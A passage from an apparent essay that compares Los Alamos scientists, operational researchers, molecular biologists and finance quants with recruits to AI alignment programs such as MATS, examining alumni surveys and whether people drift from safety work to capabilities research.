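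Misuse of sound work seems most likely to do serious harm. AI companies decide what to do with the results of safety research, and they profit from releasing new models. If a researcher builds an accurate test for one kind of misbehaviour, a company can treat a good score as evidence that the model is safe in general, much as investors treated a top credit rating. This is a prediction about what companies will do, as is Wei Dai's worry about legible problems.

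More training for newcomers would do little to prevent such misuse. The quants already understood what was wrong with their model, and Li's team had worked out what the mortgage securities were worth. A newcomer who designs a safety test should therefore ask who will use the score, what decision it will affect, and whether anyone will be paid more if the model passes.

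## Whether recruits stayed with the purpose that drew them

The quants who distrusted the Gaussian copula kept using it because everyone around them did. Recruits to the other programs also found, sometimes within a year or two, that their work no longer matched their reason for joining.

### After the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. He spent months looking for a reason to justify working on one, and settled on deterring Hitler from using a German bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says he never had any other reason.

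Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944. That March, General Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was staying and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat calls this a "disagreeable shock". Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of an arms race after the war. But Rotblat stayed until James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. An obituary in The New York Review of Books links this news to evidence that an American mission found in Strasbourg, which the Allies captured only in late November, so the date is uncertain. Both accounts agree that the news made him decide to leave.

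When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's security chief produced a thick dossier of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and give away the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that agents had invented conversations in it, and the security chief let him go on condition that he told nobody his reason for leaving. He said instead that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's short profile *Joseph Rotblat*, he learned in March 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her. He spent the rest of his academic career on medical uses of nuclear physics.

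Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*. He couldn't explain his decision to his colleagues, so any example he set was lost on them. Robert Wilson, who was responsible for the cyclotron Rotblat had used in his experiments, nevertheless said in the documentary *Day After Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that he knew of nobody who had left, or even suggested leaving, when Germany was defeated. Wilson could not understand why he hadn't left himself, except that the idea "simply was not in the air".

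Rotblat later collected his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but stayed because they feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Those who hoped to shorten the war with Japan had a serious new purpose. But some who stayed say they never made that choice. Richard Feynman said in the BBC's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981) that he had joined because of the German threat and did not reconsider when it ended: "I simply didn't think, okay?" Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's physicist brother, recalled in the film that nobody slowed down after Germany surrendered. He blamed the "machinery" of the project, which had made everyone anxious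 to see the bomb work. The laboratory had switched to six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned that the German effort had failed.

Wilson held a meeting about whether to continue, probably between January and April 1945. He recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* that Robert Oppenheimer advised him against holding it, then came and dominated the discussion. Oppenheimer argued that the countries about to set up the United Nations should know that atomic bombs were possible, and that they would be planning the peace in ignorance if the army kept the bomb secret. The scientists agreed and went back to work. But the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test. Work went on as before, even though the new reason for hurrying had lapsed too.

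Scientists at the University of Chicago, who had designed the reactors, behaved differently. Byers (2002) points out in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that they had solved most of their technical problems by 1944 and had more time to talk. In June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan. A scientific panel that included Oppenheimer advised against a demonstration.

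Overwork may well explain part of the difference, since both groups belonged to the same project. But Chicago also had Leo Szilard, who had worried about the bomb's consequences longer than almost anyone. And the debate reached Los Alamos through Wilson, who travelled to Chicago about once a month as a technical courier and passed on what he heard in both places.

The project's managers had their own reasons to continue. In March 1945 an official asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves replied that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. According to Groves's record of the conversation, which Byers quotes, the two men agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

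Several things made it easier for Rotblat to leave. He had worked out his reason for himself, and it depended on a single fact that he could check. Chadwick gave him intelligence that most of his colleagues did not have. He already planned to return to Europe after the war. Few others had all these advantages, so their staying is weak evidence that they cared less. Wilson says in the second part of *The Day after Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that he gave up his security clearance after the war and never worked on bombs again.

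### Going home in 1945

Most of the academics in operational research left when the war ended. They had joined to help win it, and they had laboratories to go back to. Blackett returned to physics and won a Nobel Prize in 1948 for his work on cosmic rays, and Andrew Huxley resumed his research on nerves.

Some of the wartime scientists thought this was how it should be. They saw operational research as a period of service, not a career. Temporary service has some advantages. A scientist on loan can tell an admiral he is wrong without risking a pension, and new arrivals notice things that long-serving staff no longer see. But each time people leave, the section loses what they have learned about the work.

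Others wanted to carry on in peacetime. William Thomas's *Useful history of operations research* (OR/MS Today, 2015) describes hopes for a profession that would absorb cost accounting, market research and time-and-motion studies. In 1951 the head of the US Army's Operations Research Office proposed a group at the White House to work on "national political objectives". Industry and government took up the subject, and Kirby's *Operational Research in War and Peace* (2003) reports that British universities were teaching it by the 1960s. But Thomas finds that its early supporters mostly failed to achieve their larger ambitions. They had underestimated how good existing managers and consultants were, and struggled to show what they could add.

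Mathematical methods gave the profession something distinctive to offer. From the mid-1950s it adopted several that had mostly been developed elsewhere, such as the theory of queues. Suppose customers arrive at random at a counter where a clerk serves an average of ten an hour, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model, if eight arrive each hour, a customer spends half an hour there on average, including the wait. If nine arrive, the average doubles to an hour, which an experienced manager might not guess.

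These methods soon dominated the field. People who saw the field as general scientific investigation complained that academics were losing touch with practical problems. Thomas suggests that it may instead have been keeping its valuable work and discarding the rest, and makes a strong case that it would have faded without the mathematics. The profession survived, but much of it no longer worked as Blackett's scientists had, sitting beside a commander and working out from the records what was going wrong.

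### Departments and salaries

Newcomers to molecular biology could stay because universities and research councils created positions for them, including as heads of departments. Aaron Novick, who had taken the phage course with Szilard in 1947, founded an institute of molecular biology at the University of Oregon in 1959. The small Cambridge unit where Watson and Crick had worked became part of a large new laboratory in 1962.

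Several of the leaders then left the subject they had created. Delbrück had turned in the early 1950s to a fungus that bends toward light, because he wanted to understand how living things sense the world. Sydney Brenner took up a tiny worm in the 1960s to study how genes build a nervous system, and Crick moved to brain research in the 1970s. They had come for a deep unsolved problem, and once they understood the gene well enough, they looked for another. A field that attracts people with an unsolved problem will probably lose some of them once the problem is solved.

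Pay did more to keep the quants in finance. Derman's first love was physics, but he worked for banks until 2002, when he was in his fifties, and then moved to Columbia University. It's hard to tell how much he stayed for the salary and how much for lack of an alternative. Physicists had left academia because jobs there were scarce, and their chances of getting one were even worse after several years without publishing physics. Jim Simons had enough money to return to research without needing a university to hire him. He set up a foundation that became a major funder of mathematics and basic science, and in his sixties he began publishing geometry again.

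Physics lost some able people this way, but a physicist who leaves to price bonds doesn't make the remaining problems in physics harder. An alignment recruit who moves to capabilities research, however, may help create the systems that alignment researchers are trying to make safe.

### Where MATS alumni went

MATS has surveyed its alumni twice. In the 2024 survey, 72 people from its first four programs replied, a response rate of 46 percent. MATS reports that 49 percent of respondents were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person, or 1.4 percent, reported working on capabilities.

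The people who didn't reply could change these figures a lot. A response rate of 46 percent implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment. If none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share was 36 percent, and if all of them did, it was 90 percent. The number working on capabilities could have been from one to 86. The extremes are very unlikely, but people who have left the field have less reason to fill in its surveys.

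Even the respondents were hard to classify. MATS lists three alumni who chose "AI capabilities", two of whom replied too late to be included in the statistics. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third worked with startups meant to improve AI safety.

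The analysis of the 2025 survey covers 106 of its 123 respondents and comes from the same set of documents as the analyses of MATS admissions. MATS warns that respondents were probably more engaged and successful than other alumni. In the analysis, about 64 percent had published something since the program and about 46 percent had received funding. Both figures count a missing answer as "no", and the newest alumni had little time to do either.

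The employment figures are much less useful, because they don't show how many alumni went to frontier labs. Across the cohorts, about 101 of the 106 people count as working for an AI safety organisation and 86 as working for a frontier lab, so at least 81 must be in both groups. The frontier-lab group includes all 18 people from the latest cohort. The written summary gives a range of 50 to 80 percent or more for safety organisations, but no cohort in the table is below 83 percent.

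The survey also asked what alumni credited for their later success:

| What MATS gave them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

According to the summary, connections and résumés dominate the list, but skill comes first in the table. Grouping the answers partly reconciles the two, since résumés, connections and references together received 75 mentions. Alumni seem to value both what they learned and the evidence that somebody had vouched for them. An outsider probably needs that evidence more than a machine-learning graduate does, but the survey doesn't separate the two groups.

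In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10 percent have co-founded safety startups. The 80 percent figure is close to the 2024 result, but MATS did not explain there how it counted. The figure presumably includes safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so citing it doesn't answer people who object to working for those companies at all.

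### From safety to capabilities

Critics of entry programs worry that the programs train staff for the companies creating the danger. The skills overlap a great deal, because someone who can run careful experiments on a language model can also help improve one. Frontier labs pay far more than most non-profits, and alumni who depend on short grants may find the higher pay hard to resist. One said in the 2024 survey that grant-funded work had become too stressful after years of applying for safety jobs.

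The critics also think the labs influence whom programs admit. Labs want people who can do machine-learning research, so mentors ask for them and programs select them. A fellowship that leads to well-paid jobs then attracts applicants who mostly want the job. Suppose a program has 200 applicants who care mainly about safety and 200 who care mainly about their careers, all equally skilled. If it selects on skill alone, about half its fellows will care mainly about safety. If the second group grows to 2,000, that share falls to about 9 percent, even though the program's standards haven't changed.

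MATS has some protection against this because applicants describe their motivation at the first stage. But its 2026 formula for empirical applicants had no separate score for commitment to safety. Its better coders were rated slightly lower on commitment, which is weak evidence that skill and commitment don't always go together.

Defenders reply that many good mentors care most about research ability and think people can learn the larger strategy on the job. They also expect judgment to matter more as AI takes over more of the coding. The critics doubt that people can learn on the job to care about a risk they have never taken seriously, especially at a company that profits from taking that risk.

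Many of the senior mathematicians who joined OpenAI in 2026 had apparently never considered the risk of extinction, so they had no safety purpose to drift from. Jacob Tsimerman, who went there to work on safety, was an exception. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* mainly aims to keep such people out of the labs, but one commenter doubted that telling people what not to do would work without offering them something else to do. Another pointed out that a lab job makes more sense if the main danger is that people will misuse AI.

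One reader suggested that not all technically able people need good strategic judgment, because in most institutions a few people supply it for the rest. Los Alamos worked this way, and when some of its scientists asked whether to continue, Oppenheimer gave them the answer. How well this arrangement works depends on the people in charge and the pressures on them.

There are good reasons to do safety work inside a lab. Some of it needs the unreleased models and customer records that only the companies have. A safety team can also influence how the company trains its next model. One MATS alumnus paused a PhD to join an Anthropic team that deliberately builds models with dangerous flaws to study them. The alumnus hoped the work would inform policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, and wanted engineering experience and savings. The labs hire people with this kind of background, and Anthropic has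 offered jobs to many participants in its Fellows Program.

These replies justify taking a safety job at a lab, but they don't show that the person will still be doing safety work three years later, or that the work will only make models safer. For example, training models on human feedback began largely as alignment research, and it also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell.

Measuring drift would require following everyone who entered a program, including those who ignore surveys, and recording what they work on as well as who employs them. It would also require knowing what they would have done without the program. One alumnus said in the 2024 survey that they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, while another had left a job as a machine-learning engineer. If both ended up in capabilities research, MATS would have added the first to that field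 and returned the second to work similar to their old job. Comparing people a program barely admitted with those it barely rejected would give a rough estimate of its effect on what people go on to work on.

It would be hard to predict, even from good employment records, what people will do when their reason for the work disappears. In the summer of 1944, most of the scientists at Los Alamos could truthfully have said they were there because of Germany. A year later Germany had surrendered, and nearly all of them were still building the bomb.
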